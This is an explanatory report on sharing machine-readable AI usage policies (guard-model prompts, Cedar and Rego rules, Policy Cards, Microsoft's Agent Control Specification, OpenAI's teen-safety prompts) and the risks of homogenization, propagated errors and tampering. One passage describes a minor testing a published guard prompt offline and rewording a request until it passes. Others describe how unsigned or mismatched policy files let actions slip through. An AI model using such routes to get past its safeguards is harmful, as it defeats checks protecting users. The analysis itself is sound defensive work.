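# Sharing machine-readable AI usage policies between organizations: benefits and hazards

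## What a shared AI policy file is and what could go wrong

An organization that deploys an AI system, such as a shop with a chatbot or a hospital with a staff assistant, has to decide what the system may say or do, for whom and under what conditions. These decisions are its AI usage policy. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) points out that in many organizations they are scattered across contracts, risk registers and process documents. Since 2025, several companies and research groups have published ways to write them instead as a policy file, which is a set of rules in a fixed format that software can load, check and apply.

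An organization can give a file of this kind to another organization or publish it for anyone to use. Sharing it could spare small deployers work they are poorly placed to do, but it could also give a great many systems the same blind spots.

### One rule written three ways

A supermarket's website might have a chatbot that answers questions and can add goods to a customer's basket. The chatbot must follow a rule in the staff handbook: "Do not help anyone under the legal drinking age to obtain alcohol." A new employee understands this at once and can ask a manager about unusual cases, but writing the rule in a handbook doesn't make software obey it. *What is Policy?*, from the Open Policy Agent project, which builds open-source rule-checking software, warns that rules kept in wikis and in colleagues' memories offer few guarantees of enforcement.

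The second version is a prompt for a guard model, a language model that judges whether a text or action breaks a written policy given to it. The guard model receives the policy and the text, and returns a label. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which accompanies a guard model that anyone can download, recommends four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria, and a few examples close to the borderline. The alcohol rule might then read:

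```
INSTRUCTIONS  Decide whether the message seeks help in getting
              alcohol to a minor. Answer 1 if it does, 0 if not.
DEFINITIONS   Minor: a person under 18.
VIOLATES (1)  Ways for a minor to buy alcohol, to get past an age
              check, or to have an adult buy it for them.
SAFE (0)      The legal drinking age; the effects of alcohol on
              young people; cooking with wine.
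EXAMPLES      "I'm 16, which shops never ask for ID?"            1
              "How do I talk to my 15-year-old about drinking?"  0
```

Much of this is based on a sample rule from IBM in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026). The supermarket can change the rule by editing the text, whereas an ordinary classifier would need new training examples and another round of training. OpenAI also advertises that developers can give the guard model policies they "draw from other sources", which makes such prompts worth exchanging.

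The third version is for a policy engine, software that takes a policy file and a description of a request or action and returns a decision such as allow or deny. In Cedar, a rule language that Amazon's cloud division AWS developed, it could look like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Shop::Action::"AddToBasket", resource)
when   { context.input.category == "alcohol" }
unless { principal.hasTag("adult") && principal.getTag("adult") == "yes" };
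```

This rule stops customers from adding alcohol to the basket unless their account is marked as belonging to a confirmed adult. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* stresses that identical requests always get identical decisions, which no one can promise of a language model. However, the engine can use only the facts that other software passes to it. It will stop the sale, but this rule does not prevent a chatbot from telling a teenager which corner shop never asks for ID.

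Shared policy files need a schema, which is an agreed definition of the fields a file must or may contain and the values they take. A program can then reject a malformed file before it goes live. In the schema that Mavračić proposes, a rule may allow, deny or require escalation to a person, and any other value fails the check. The check will catch a misspelt value or a missing date, but not a correctly formatted value that is wrong, such as a drinking age of 18 in a country where the legal age is 21.

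### Where the check happens

NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five places for checks in a running system: the user's input, the documents the system retrieves, the course of the dialogue, the system's calls to outside tools, and the final output. Checks on input and output are the most common. Microsoft divides an AI agent's run into eight points, from start-up to shutdown.

Suppose a 16-year-old asks the supermarket's chatbot for a bottle of vodka. A guard model can screen the message before the chatbot's model sees it. If the message passes and the chatbot tries to add vodka to the basket, the policy engine can refuse that step. A guard model can then screen the chatbot's reply before the customer reads it. The guard model and policy engine only make decisions, and the surrounding software has to carry them out.

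The two kinds of check also get the customer's age from different sources. The engine can take it from the account record. AWS points out that the language model cannot alter a fact from a login token, whereas details of the order come from the model itself and could be wrong. The guard model has to infer age from the conversation, so it can mistake a minor for an adult or an adult for a minor. The documentation for Promptfoo, a testing tool, notes that signs of a minor may appear in an earlier message or in a request on behalf of a younger friend or sibling. It also warns against flagging a message merely because it mentions a party or a store that does not ask for ID. Doing so would produce a false positive, a harmless case that a rule wrongly blocks or flags. The parent in the example prompt would be another.

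### What organizations can share, and how

Organizations can share a policy format, the rules written in it, or lists of named items, and the risks differ with each. If they share only the format, each adopter still makes every decision. Two supermarkets can use the same fields and software but write opposite rules. Baracaldo and colleagues, for example, use one schema for a place where adults may drink and for a place that bans alcohol. If organizations share rules, such as the text of the alcohol prompt with its definitions and examples, adopters take on somebody else's judgement about a class of cases. If they share a list, such as accounts that have resold alcohol to minors or crawlers (programs that collect web pages) that a site wants to keep out, adopters receive a verdict about particular accounts or companies, often without the reasons. A mistake in the list affects someone identifiable.

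Adopters can either copy a shared policy file or subscribe to it. An adopter who copies the file takes it once and does not receive later changes. OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack*, a set of guard-model prompts that includes one on age-restricted goods, works this way. A developer picks a prompt, edits it, and runs matching test cases to see what the edits did. An adopter who subscribes loads the file from its maintainer repeatedly and receives every change automatically. In the sample configuration in Open Policy Agent's *Bundles*, the engine checks a remote server for new rules every 10 to 20 seconds and enforces them as soon as they load. If the maintainer corrects a mistake, adopters who copied the file keep the mistake until they happen to check for changes. Subscribers get the correction within seconds, but they would get a new mistake just as quickly.

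A local override is a change an adopter makes to a shared policy for its own deployment. An adopter that copied the file can simply edit it, though each edit makes the author's later versions harder to merge. If the adopter subscribes to the policy instead, the system must be designed to preserve its changes when updates arrive. Open Policy Agent, for example, lets a shared file specify which part of the rule set it controls, so an update overwrites that part and leaves the adopter's own rules unchanged.

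The same software can attach a revision label and a digital signature to each file, and if a required signature fails to verify, the engine keeps the old rules. The label and signature are part of a rule's provenance, the record of who wrote it, what evidence it was based on, and what has changed since. A signature shows only where the file came from and whether anyone altered it on the way, so a signed file can still lack any evidence for its rules.

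### The case for sharing

Writing rules for AI use takes a lot of work, and many organizations are writing much the same ones. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Banks et al., 2025) describes developing and enforcing policies at scale as technically demanding and resource-intensive. It says in-house policy languages make it hard for organizations to work together, and proposes templates that a community would maintain for everyone. The IBM group drew on existing benchmarks and frameworks to gather draft policies for 102 risks, and its reviewers cut them to 80, partly because so many overlapped.

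Small deployers may also lack people with the expertise to write a policy. According to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), even experienced teams struggle to turn a safety goal into precise rules, because the task requires knowledge of both the subject and AI. In the same announcement, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advised on OpenAI's policies for teen safety, says that many developers start from scratch and that shared policies could set a "safety floor" for all of them.

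A common format also makes policies easier to compare and audit. In an example from AWS, a rule allows discounts on large orders unless they contain limited-edition goods. An editor then adds a condition to the exception, so that it applies only to orders above 200 units. This loosens the rule, even though the extra condition makes it look stricter, because an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old version blocked, now goes through. A program that compares the two versions reports the difference at once, while a person reading two staff handbooks could easily miss it.

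These arguments are plausible, but most come from organizations that publish the formats, rules or software. None of these organizations has measured how much effort sharing saves or how much harm it prevents.

### Three hazards

The first hazard is homogenization, in which many organizations make the same decisions, and the same mistakes, about the same cases. If every supermarket chatbot in a country used the same alcohol prompt, and its wording mistakenly blocked a parent asking how to talk to a 15-year-old about drinking, all of them would refuse to help. Today, a parent refused by one chatbot can try another.

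A propagated error is a mistake in a shared rule that spreads to everyone who adopts the rule. AWS gives the example of a refund rule that requires a customer to be a Gold member *and* a Platinum member, where the author meant *or*. Nobody can be both, so if the rule were in a shared file, the error would stop automatic refunds at every shop that used the file.

Rule disclosure means letting outsiders, including adversaries, read the rules enforced against them. A 16-year-old who finds the supermarket's prompt online can run it at home on the same downloadable guard model and reword his request until the model returns 0. When OpenAI published its teen policies, it said they do not reflect the full extent of its internal policies or safeguards.

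Researchers disagree most about homogenization, which they have studied mainly in hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems with common components fail the same people. They found that sharing training data reliably made this more likely, while building on a shared model had mixed effects that depended largely on how developers adapted the model to its task. A policy file is a different kind of component, so neither paper's results apply directly to it.

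Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry is overblown. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants end up without one whether employers use one algorithm or many. They grant that this doesn't hold if each firm hires everyone above a set score. A chatbot is much closer to that second case, because it has no fixed stock of answers and refusing the parent frees nothing for anyone else. This argument therefore gives little support to shared AI policies. They also argue that faults are easier to find and remove when outcomes trace back to a single system, which applies better to policy files. But that advantage depends on how an organization adopted the file, since a repair reaches subscribers and may never reach those who copied it.

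People notice a propagated error sooner when it makes a policy block too much than when it makes the policy allow too much. Customers who are wrongly refused a refund complain. AWS also describes a discount rule whose conditions cover every possible order, so every order gets the discount. The people who profit from that mistake have no reason to report it. Automated analysis can find both mistakes in a language as strict as Cedar. A guard-model prompt is written in ordinary prose, so a deployer can only check it by trying it on test cases.

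### Why older practices serve as evidence

Nobody yet knows how often these things happen with AI policy files, because sharing them is so new. OpenAI released its teen policies in March 2026, Microsoft followed with its format in June, and IBM with its own in August. Baracaldo and colleagues list sharing across organizations as a requirement for their format, but observe that organizations currently keep their policies to themselves. Their two user studies, with six and three participants, examined whether lawyers and engineers could work with the files. They did not examine what happens after thousands of deployers adopt the same file.

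In each of the five older practices below, independent organizations used rules or lists that others had written, and used them long enough for the consequences to become visible.

| Practice | What organizations share | Usual route |
|---|---|---|
| Website policy files (P3P for privacy, robots.txt for crawlers) | A format, and rules written in it | Copying |
| Blocklists for email and social networks | Lists of named servers and accounts | Mostly subscription |
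| Cyber-threat intelligence | Formats, and lists of addresses and files linked to attacks | Mostly subscription |
| Ad-blocking filter lists | Rules, and lists of named sites | Subscription, with local overrides |
| Open-source and responsible-use licences | Standard texts of rules | Copying |

Together they cover all three kinds of shared material and both routes. Several also involve people with a strong motive to read the rules and get around them, such as spammers, attackers and publishers who depend on advertising. Licences fit least well, since people and courts enforce most of their terms, but they show what happens when thousands of projects reuse a legal text that few of their developers could have written.

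The analogy has a weak point in nearly all of these cases, because most of the older rules match exact strings, such as addresses on a list, while a guard model interprets sentences. Two adopters of the same text can therefore get different decisions if they run different models, which might reduce homogenization but make errors harder to trace. The choice of cases is also biased, because practices that lasted for decades or failed in public left a long record, and those that faded quietly are missing. So the cases can show that a hazard is real and how it arises, but they are a poor guide to how often AI deployers should expect it.

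## Portable formats for AI policies

The policy formats that appeared in 2025 and 2026 control different things. IBM's format controls what a chatbot may include in its replies. Policy Cards and Microsoft's Agent Control Specification control the actions of AI agents, systems in which a language model uses tools such as email or payment software. A blueprint from MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for AI benchmarks, controls who may use a dataset or a model. With each format, one organization's software can read a file another organization wrote. The rules may not work as their author intended, however, because much of what determines their effect lies outside the file.

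### IBM's format for replies

Older policy languages specify which users may open which resources. Baracaldo and colleagues designed their Actionable Policy schema to cover what those languages do not, including what a reply may contain, how the model should decline a request, and what the application should record when someone violates the policy. The schema uses YAML, an indented text format common in software configuration files. Each file covers a group of related risks, with an entry for each risk.

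The main part of an entry is two plain-English lists: `reply_cannot_contain`, which covers what must never appear in a reply, and `reply_may_contain`, which covers what the model may include. A third field, `short_reply_type`, sets the type of reply. Its seven common values include an explicit refusal, a polite change of subject, a partial answer, a transfer to a human, and a normal answer that the system logs for review.

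The `exception` field holds a code that the application raises when someone violates the policy. This works like an exception in programming, where the part of a program that detects an error sends a labelled signal and another part decides how to respond. In a system of several agents, a different agent can handle the signal.

IBM's two sample policies on alcohol use the same fields to opposite effect.

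| Field | Where adults may drink | Where alcohol is banned |
|---|---|---|
| Requests covered | Minors getting or drinking beer | Anything about drinking alcohol |
| `reply_cannot_contain` | How a minor can get alcohol or evade an age check; anything that encourages underage drinking or makes it seem normal | Any facts about alcoholic drinks; places that sell them; recipes that use them |
| `reply_may_contain` | The legal drinking age; effects on a growing body; where to find help | An explanation that the topic is unavailable; alcohol-free alternatives |
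| `short_reply_type` | `EXPLICIT_REFUSAL` | `POLITE_REDIRECT` |
| `exception` | `ALCOHOL_MINORS_EXCEPTION` | `ALCOHOL_PROHIBITION_EXCEPTION` |

If a teenager asks what beer does to the brain, the chatbot could answer under the permissive policy but would change the subject under the other. Both files are correctly formatted. The kind of jurisdiction appears only in the risk group's name and a free-text description, so a person has to read them to notice that a file belongs in another country.

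IBM's tools use these files for monitoring and training. One script converts a file into criteria for Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model, which then checks conversations as they happen. For training, a pipeline gives a language model the list of forbidden content and has it write questions meant to elicit that content. The pipeline removes near-duplicates and keeps the questions that Granite Guardian rates as unsafe. The language model then answers each one, guided by the list of permitted content, and the pipeline keeps the answers that Granite Guardian rates as safe.

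Baracaldo and colleagues used such data to train adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Training makes a mistake in a shared file harder to undo, because an organization that loads the corrected file must also generate new data and retrain its adapter.

### What lawyers and engineers did with the files

In the first of IBM's two user studies, six participants, including legal experts, cybersecurity specialists and AI scientists, worked on the 102 ready-made draft policies. Five were debaters, who could correct the wording, fill gaps, and merge or delete policies. The sixth was the approver, who had real authority in the organization. The approver stayed out of the discussion and ruled on each policy as if it were about to go into use.

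Removing duplicates helped shrink the pool to 80. Some duplicates were already in the drafts, and the debaters added others under new names. The approver also rejected some policies because the risks did not need mitigating in IBM's scenario. This is the closest the paper comes to testing reuse. The drafts drew on other people's rules, and before someone with authority would accept them, they had to be reworked by a team of specialists, which a small organization downloading the same drafts would not have.

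The second experiment involved three new legal experts. The lead expert received an overview of the format and the policies approved in the first experiment, picked a risk that he thought was missing, and wrote a draft, which he refined with the other two. The result was good enough to feed into the training pipeline. The lawyers copied the YAML file into Word, where they could track changes, instead of editing it directly. Legal experts in the first experiment had also preferred chat and meetings to Git, the version-control system that held the files. These habits are bad for provenance because the reasons for a change stay in a chat or a Word document when the file is passed on.

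Both groups largely ignored what Baracaldo and colleagues call metadata: the version, the exception code and the reply type. The researchers suggest hiding some of these fields while people draft a policy and letting software developers fill them in later. That seems fine for an exception code, but the reply type determines whether a distressed teenager gets a flat refusal or is put through to a person. A lawyer or child-safety specialist is better placed than a developer to make that choice. An organization that adopts a shared file would also inherit the choice, perhaps without knowing that no expert had made it.

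The debaters spent so much time looking for overlaps that IBM built a tool to help. It compares two policies and estimates from their keywords whether they cover the same topic, related topics or different ones. It then lists three kinds of difference:

- content that one policy permits and the other forbids, which it can rate as high severity
- different reply types for the same topic
- risks that appear in only one of the policies

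An organization could run the tool on a downloaded policy and its own before combining them. The two alcohol policies should produce a warning about reply types, since one calls for refusal and the other for a change of subject. But the tool relies on topic similarity, so it can miss a conflict or report a false one, and IBM advises experts to check its output. It also cannot determine which policy should take precedence, and each of the alcohol policies is right for its original setting.

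Baracaldo and colleagues think that rules have to differ between organizations, so they offer a common format in which each can write its own. This need for different rules helps to explain IBM's remark that organizations do not currently share their policies. The researchers do publish sample policies that anyone may reuse, but with a disclaimer that IBM does not endorse them.

### Policy Cards and what validation proves

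A Policy Card, a format that Mavračić proposed in October 2025, applies to one deployed agent. It is a file in JSON, a common text format, and has ten required sections. Some identify the card, describe the deployment and its jurisdiction, cite the applicable laws and internal policies, and set out the rules. The others cover duties (such as notifying users), logging, performance targets, the procedure for changing the card, links to regulatory frameworks such as the EU AI Act, and related documents.

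Each rule names an actor, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect (allow, deny or escalate). In Mavračić's example for a British bank, an agent may make a payment of up to 2,000 pounds to a known payee if the customer has passed the identity check and the fraud-risk score is below 0.70. If the score is higher, a person must approve the payment. If the payee is on a sanctions list, the agent must refuse.

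Exceptions to the rules expire. In a card for a hospital's triage assistant, remote clinics can override a rule for 12 hours if two people approve. The card itself can also have start and end dates. This is useful for copied files, because an old copy that nobody maintains would eventually show that it is out of date.

Mavračić's validator checks that a card has all ten sections and no unknown fields, that dates and identifiers are correctly formatted, and that the end date does not precede the start date. It also checks that the system keeps its logs at least as long as the interval between reviews, and that any evidence a rule requires is on the list of things to log. A card that passes is complete and well formed, which is useful when the file comes from an unfamiliar organization.

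However, the schema treats a rule's condition as free text. If an editor typed 7.0 instead of 0.70 throughout the bank's card, the card would still pass validation, and if the scores run from 0 to 1, no payment would ever count as risky.

Even without a typing error, the three payment rules printed in the paper leave some payments uncovered and conflict on others. Suppose a customer with a clean record sends 500 pounds to a new payee. Automatic approval requires a known payee, escalation for new payees starts at 1,000 pounds, and the refusal rule covers only failed identity checks, sanctions and signs of fraud or tampering, so none of the three rules applies. Now suppose the customer sends 50 pounds to a known payee, but from an unexpected location. One rule allows the payment and another requires escalation. The full card may settle both cases elsewhere, but none of the checks Mavračić lists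 covers such gaps or contradictions. He proposes translating cards into languages such as Cedar in future, which would let software search for them.

Better software still would not show whether a rule suits the organization adopting it. The right payment limit depends on a bank's customers and its fraud losses. The triage card sets a 15-minute target for the median handover to a clinician, which might be easy for a city hospital but impossible for a rural one. The validator also requires at least one reference to each of three regulatory frameworks, but the author types these in, so they do not prove that the agent complies.

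### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that connects the model to its tools. Each framework has its own place for adding checks, so a company that uses three frameworks has to write the same policy three times. In June 2026 Microsoft introduced the Agent Control Specification (ACS) to solve this problem. It is part of Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit.

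An ACS file, called a manifest, specifies which policy to check, when, and with what information. The rules are in a separate file, which can be written in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent. The manifest can set checks at eight points: when the agent starts, when user input arrives, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, before the final output, and when the agent shuts down.

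Microsoft gives the example of an email agent that must not write to anyone outside the company. Shortened, and with comments added, its manifest looks like this:

```
policies:
  email_policy: { type: rego, bundle: ./policy }   # where to find the rule
intervention_points:
  pre_tool_call:                                   # when to check it
    policy: { id: email_policy }
    policy_target: "$.tool_call.args"              # what to examine
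tools:
  send_email: { clearance: internal }              # facts about the tool
```

When the agent tries to send a message, the check runs as follows:

1. The model asks to use `send_email` and supplies an address.
2. The program that runs the agent, called the host, pauses and gives ACS a snapshot of the situation, including the name of the tool and the address.
3. ACS finds in the manifest that `email_policy` applies before tools run. It picks out the details of the message and adds the tool's clearance label.
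4. The Rego rule examines the address and returns "deny" if the recipient is external.
5. The host receives the decision and does not send the message.

Microsoft runs this example from two programming environments, Python and Node.js, with the same manifest and gets the same decision in both. This helps a company with many agents because its security team can write a rule once and review it in one place.

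Microsoft points out that an agent's permission to post in a chat channel may be harmless until the agent has read a confidential document. ACS has no memory of its own, so a rule about this can work only if the host tracks what the agent has read and includes it in the snapshot.

The system also fails closed, meaning it blocks the action when a check cannot be completed. According to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* page, any error during a check produces a "deny", and the host must block the action if a rule requires human approval but nobody has set up a way to give it. Failing closed does not help when a check runs without error but relies on incorrect information.

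### Why a portable file may not fit another organization

In Microsoft's example, the file moves between programs that use the same tool and the same labels, but another organization may have neither. The email rule needs a way to identify internal addresses, most likely a list of the company's own domains. An organization that copied the rule with this list would block its agent from emailing its own staff and allow it to email the original company's staff. Its email tool might also have another name, or store the address in a field called `recipients` instead of `to`. Companies might also differ on whether the label `internal` includes contractors.

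Some mismatches cause silent failures. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification for another kind of rule file in the same toolkit, requires the engine to treat a condition as false, without reporting an error, if it refers to a field that does not exist. If no rule matches, the engine allows the action unless the file sets a different default. A copied rule that denies something on the basis of a missing field will therefore never take effect. Mismatched tool names can cause the same problem. One sample rule blocks a tool called `execute_code`. At an organization that calls its tool `run_code`, the rule would match nothing, and the agent could run any code.

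The safer default is to block any tool the policy doesn't list. Arango (2026) does this in the Agent Identity Protocol, a draft format for agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to software. If the policy has the wrong name for a tool, the agent stops working and someone is likely to complain. A rule can also include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the tool's name, description and expected inputs. If any of these change, the hash no longer matches and the software blocks the tool. This protects the organization that wrote the policy but makes the file less portable, because another organization's version of the tool will probably have a different hash.

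In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) try to make rules less dependent on local names. They observe that in most current policy languages, a rule protecting health information must list every type of record it covers, and someone must update the list whenever a new type appears. Their prototype adds an ontology, a map of which categories belong to which. If the map places children's cancer records under health records, and health records under protected health information, one rule about protected health information covers them all.

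A shared rule could then use the broad term, and each hospital would map its own record types to it. This would still take local work, and the prohibition would not cover any record type a hospital left out. But hospital staff know their data well enough to do the mapping, even if they lack the legal expertise to write the rule.

Joshi and colleagues also argue that rules that only allow or deny actions leave out much of what organizations need. A company may let an agent install software on condition that it notifies the head of security, or waive that duty in some circumstances. It may also need to specify whose rule takes precedence when two conflict. Policy Cards have a section for duties, but an adopter that translated a card into a plain allow-or-deny language would have to rebuild those duties by hand.

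Organizations whose agents deal with each other might not need to exchange rules. Microsoft's *ADR 0008* (2026) proposes that an agent from one company could use another company's tool only if both companies' policies allowed it. The agent would present a signed statement of its limits, such as the purposes it may serve, and the tool's owner would check the request against both those limits and its own rules. A refusal would include a general reason, without the details of any rule, and a reference number that staff at both companies could use to find the case in their logs. Each company could keep its rules private and set them differently from the other's, but it would still have to write a policy.

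### Templates that a community maintains

The MLCommons blueprint is meant to save some of that work. Kassem and colleagues propose working groups of specialists in fields such as medical imaging and drug discovery. Each group would collect its field's requirements and turn them into policy templates. It would then test and review the templates in the open, release them, and update them until it retires them.

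In the blueprint's main example, a hospital offers a dataset to researchers who have signatures from certain people and have paid a fee. A researcher sends the signatures and the receipt to a policy engine. The engine checks that they are genuine and belong to the same person, then issues what the blueprint calls a capability package, which works like a ticket. A separate program called the guardian holds the data and releases it to anyone with a valid ticket. The guardian does not check the conditions for getting a ticket, so the hospital can change them without changing the guardian. For instance, the hospital could require the data to stay on secure hardware, and the engine would then issue tickets tied to a particular secure machine.

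Rules of this kind should be easier to share between organizations than the email rule. A signature or a receipt means much the same thing at every hospital, and a template could leave blanks for the signatories' names and the fee. A rule about what a chatbot may tell a teenager is harder to turn into a template because it depends on its exact wording. However, the blueprint is still a plan, and its examples are hypothetical.

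### Author, version and signature

Anyone who can alter a shared policy file can change the behaviour of every system that loads it. A change that loosens a rule, whether deliberate or accidental, is harder to notice than one that tightens it. Organizations that adopt a file therefore need to know where it came from and who has changed it, and formats differ widely in how much of this history they record.

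| Format | Author | Version of the rules | Protection against tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionable Policy schema (Baracaldo and colleagues) | No field | No field; `policy_version` refers to the schema | None in the file |
| Policy Card (Mavračić) | Owner required | Required | None in the file; the adopter stores a hash when it registers the card |
| ACS manifest (Microsoft) | Optional note | Optional note | None in the file |
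| Agent Identity Protocol (Arango) | Optional owner | Optional | Optional signature |

IBM's omission is surprising, because Baracaldo and colleagues list version tracking as a requirement and say that auditors asked IBM for it. In their experiments, the researchers tracked versions by moving files between folders in a Git repository. That works inside one company, but a file copied from the repository loses its history. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* page explains that the company cryptographically signs its language models so that users can verify where they came from, but IBM's policy schema has no equivalent.

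In Arango's format, software must reject a file whose signature fails the check. But signatures are optional, so someone who altered a file could remove its signature, and only adopters who require one are protected. None of the four formats has a field for the evidence behind an individual rule. Policy Cards come closest, with sections for applicable laws and supporting documents.

According to Microsoft's *ADR 0029* (2026), a design proposal from May, the company's Agent Governance Toolkit would load any policy file that was valid YAML, without checking a signature, publisher or hash. An intruder who could write to the policy folder could therefore change the rules for every agent in a deployment without anyone noticing. The toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* documentation notes that ACS manifests can also build on parent files at a web address, so it is important to know who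 controls that address.

Under the proposal, publishers would sign their policies. Each adopter would keep an initially empty list of publishers it trusts and could limit what each one may change. An adopter might, for example, accept content filters from a volunteer group but no changes to rules that deny actions. The software would determine what a policy affects by reading its rules, since the publisher's description could be wrong or dishonest.

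The adopter's system would also record the exact hash of every policy it had installed and refuse to load anything else. This falls between copying a policy and subscribing to it. No update, good or bad, would reach an adopter until that adopter installed it. A publisher could recall a policy that contained a serious mistake, citing "policy error", one of the four possible reasons for a recall. Adopters could also block a policy without waiting for the publisher.

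Under the proposal, if any imported policy denied an action, no other policy could permit it. This would protect adopters from careless or malicious loosening, but would limit local overrides. If a shared policy wrongly blocked a common type of refund, a shop could not fix the error by adding a rule that allowed the refund. It would have to drop the shared policy, wait for a new version, or sign its own edited copy. False positives would therefore be harder to correct locally than in a file the shop had copied and edited.

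Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records* list this proposal and the one on dealings between organizations as under review, not as accepted.

### Adoption and rival formats

There is little evidence so far that organizations are exchanging policy files, and most of it comes from companies with something to sell. ACS is in public preview, and its details may still change. Microsoft quotes eleven companies in support of it, including IBM and the consultancy KPMG, which took part in early trials. They praise consistent controls and independence from any one vendor, but none mentions using another organization's policy. IBM and KPMG both talk about using ACS in client work. If consultancies reuse the same rules across clients, many organizations could end up with identical policies without any public exchange.

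The security company Geordie says its product can import and export policies in ACS formats and also supports Cedar. This could help a customer change suppliers or use several products together. The toolkit includes templates for laws and standards such as HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records. Microsoft reports that compliance specialists and researchers want to publish more. It has left open whether the project should approve a set of "known-good" policies, who would review them, and how strictly.

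Several other formats are competing for the same ground:

- *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, ties an agent to a signed policy at the start of a session. When the agent delegates work, it can pass on narrower permissions but not broader ones.
- Another individual draft at the IETF would deliver an organization's handbook, procedures and checks to an agent as the session begins.
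- BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, from a banking standards group, lets users supply their own rules for Open Policy Agent.
- LimeCloud's *Specification* standardizes the record of each decision and leaves the choice of rule language to others.

Even ACS exists in more than one version. The Agent Governance Toolkit documentation lists five differences between the toolkit's version and the original, including a new way for a rule to alter content. A policy written for one version may therefore need changes before it works in the other.

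No AI policy format is yet as established as STIX, which security teams use to exchange information about cyberattacks. Using a variety of formats limits how far a single mistake can spread, but an organization that wants to share its rules must guess which format others can read. OpenAI's teen-safety policies avoid this problem because they are ordinary prompts that a developer can paste into almost any guard model.

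## OpenAI's published teen-safety policies, and whether one text works the same on every model

Guard models may make different decisions even when they can all read the same prompt. OpenAI's teen-safety policies are a useful case because OpenAI wrote them for its own guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, but also offers them for other models that reason before they answer.

### What OpenAI released

The policies that OpenAI published in March 2026 cover six areas:

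- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent roleplay
- age-restricted goods and services

Each area has a text file with the prompt and a separate file of test cases. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and change the files. OpenAI released the policies through the ROOST Model Community. ROOST builds open-source tools for online safety, and its *a new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes the community as a place for researchers and practitioners who use open AI models to protect online spaces.

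Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, a non-profit that studies how AI affects children, advised OpenAI on what to cover, how to structure the prompts and which borderline cases to consider. everyone.ai has also written a policy on chatbots that encourage exclusivity or overreliance. OpenAI's prompts classify pieces of content, but a teenager can come to depend on a chatbot over months of messages that are each harmless.

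When OpenAI published its teen-safety policies, it had spent the previous year dealing with lawsuits from the families of young people who died after long interactions with ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers*.

### How a guard model applies the prompt

gpt-oss-safeguard came out in October 2025 in two sizes, and it handles only text. OpenAI's user guide describes how it applies a policy:

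1. The developer puts the policy in the system message, the slot for standing instructions, and the content to check in the user message.
2. The model writes out its reasoning in a separate channel, where it compares the content with the policy's definitions and criteria.
3. It returns a label in whatever form the policy specifies. This can be a bare 0 or 1, or a label with the number of the broken rule and a short reason.

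The developer can read the reasoning to see why a message failed. Long policies make the process less reliable. The guide recommends 400 to 600 tokens, or very roughly 300 to 450 English words, and warns that each additional policy in the same prompt reduces accuracy somewhat. A developer who wants all six teen policies must therefore accept that loss or check every message six times.

Checking every message with gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and expensive, so OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look, then applies its own internal version of the model to that content. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

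Many other guard models have a built-in policy. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, for example, learned nine categories of harm from 1.19 million labelled examples (Qwen Team, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). An adopter can choose whether to treat "controversial" content as safe or unsafe, but the categories come with the model. Developers still build guards this way. The guard in *Iris Content Guard* (2026), from November, receives no policy when it runs.

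### The case for a safety floor

Shared policies could give every developer a "safety floor" only if a detailed text makes a difference. Two studies of other policies suggest that it does.

In *PolicyGuard*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) tested a policy meant to keep passwords, personal data and confidential business information out of prompts to coding assistants. gpt-oss-safeguard caught 60.1% of the sensitive prompts with a one-line instruction and 96.5% with the full 106-line policy.

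Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave general-purpose models increasing amounts of the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Models given only the names and definitions of the forbidden categories flagged far more posts than human reviewers did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised the models' F1 scores by up to 25%. F1 combines the share of harmful posts that a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The random sample behind these scores had only 27 harmful posts among 1,000, so small differences between models mean little. But every model benefited from the added detail, which a developer without a safety team would struggle to write.

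OpenAI's first reservation about its policies is that they are a starting point and not a guarantee of teen safety. It urges developers to adapt them to their products and combine them with other safeguards, such as user controls and monitoring. This advice is hard to reconcile with treating the policies as a floor, because developers who adapt them can delete rules as well as add them, and nothing in the licence sets a minimum.

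The other reservation is that the policies leave out some of OpenAI's internal rules and safeguards. An adopter can't tell which rules are missing, or whether OpenAI left them out to keep them from adversaries or because they apply only to its own products.

There seems to be no independent evaluation of the six policies, and no public count of the developers who use them. OpenAI's announcement gives no accuracy figures for them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) mainly covers how the guard model behaves as a chatbot, which is not its intended use. The report's tests in other languages also measure chatbot behavior, although OpenAI suggests that developers translate the teen policies.

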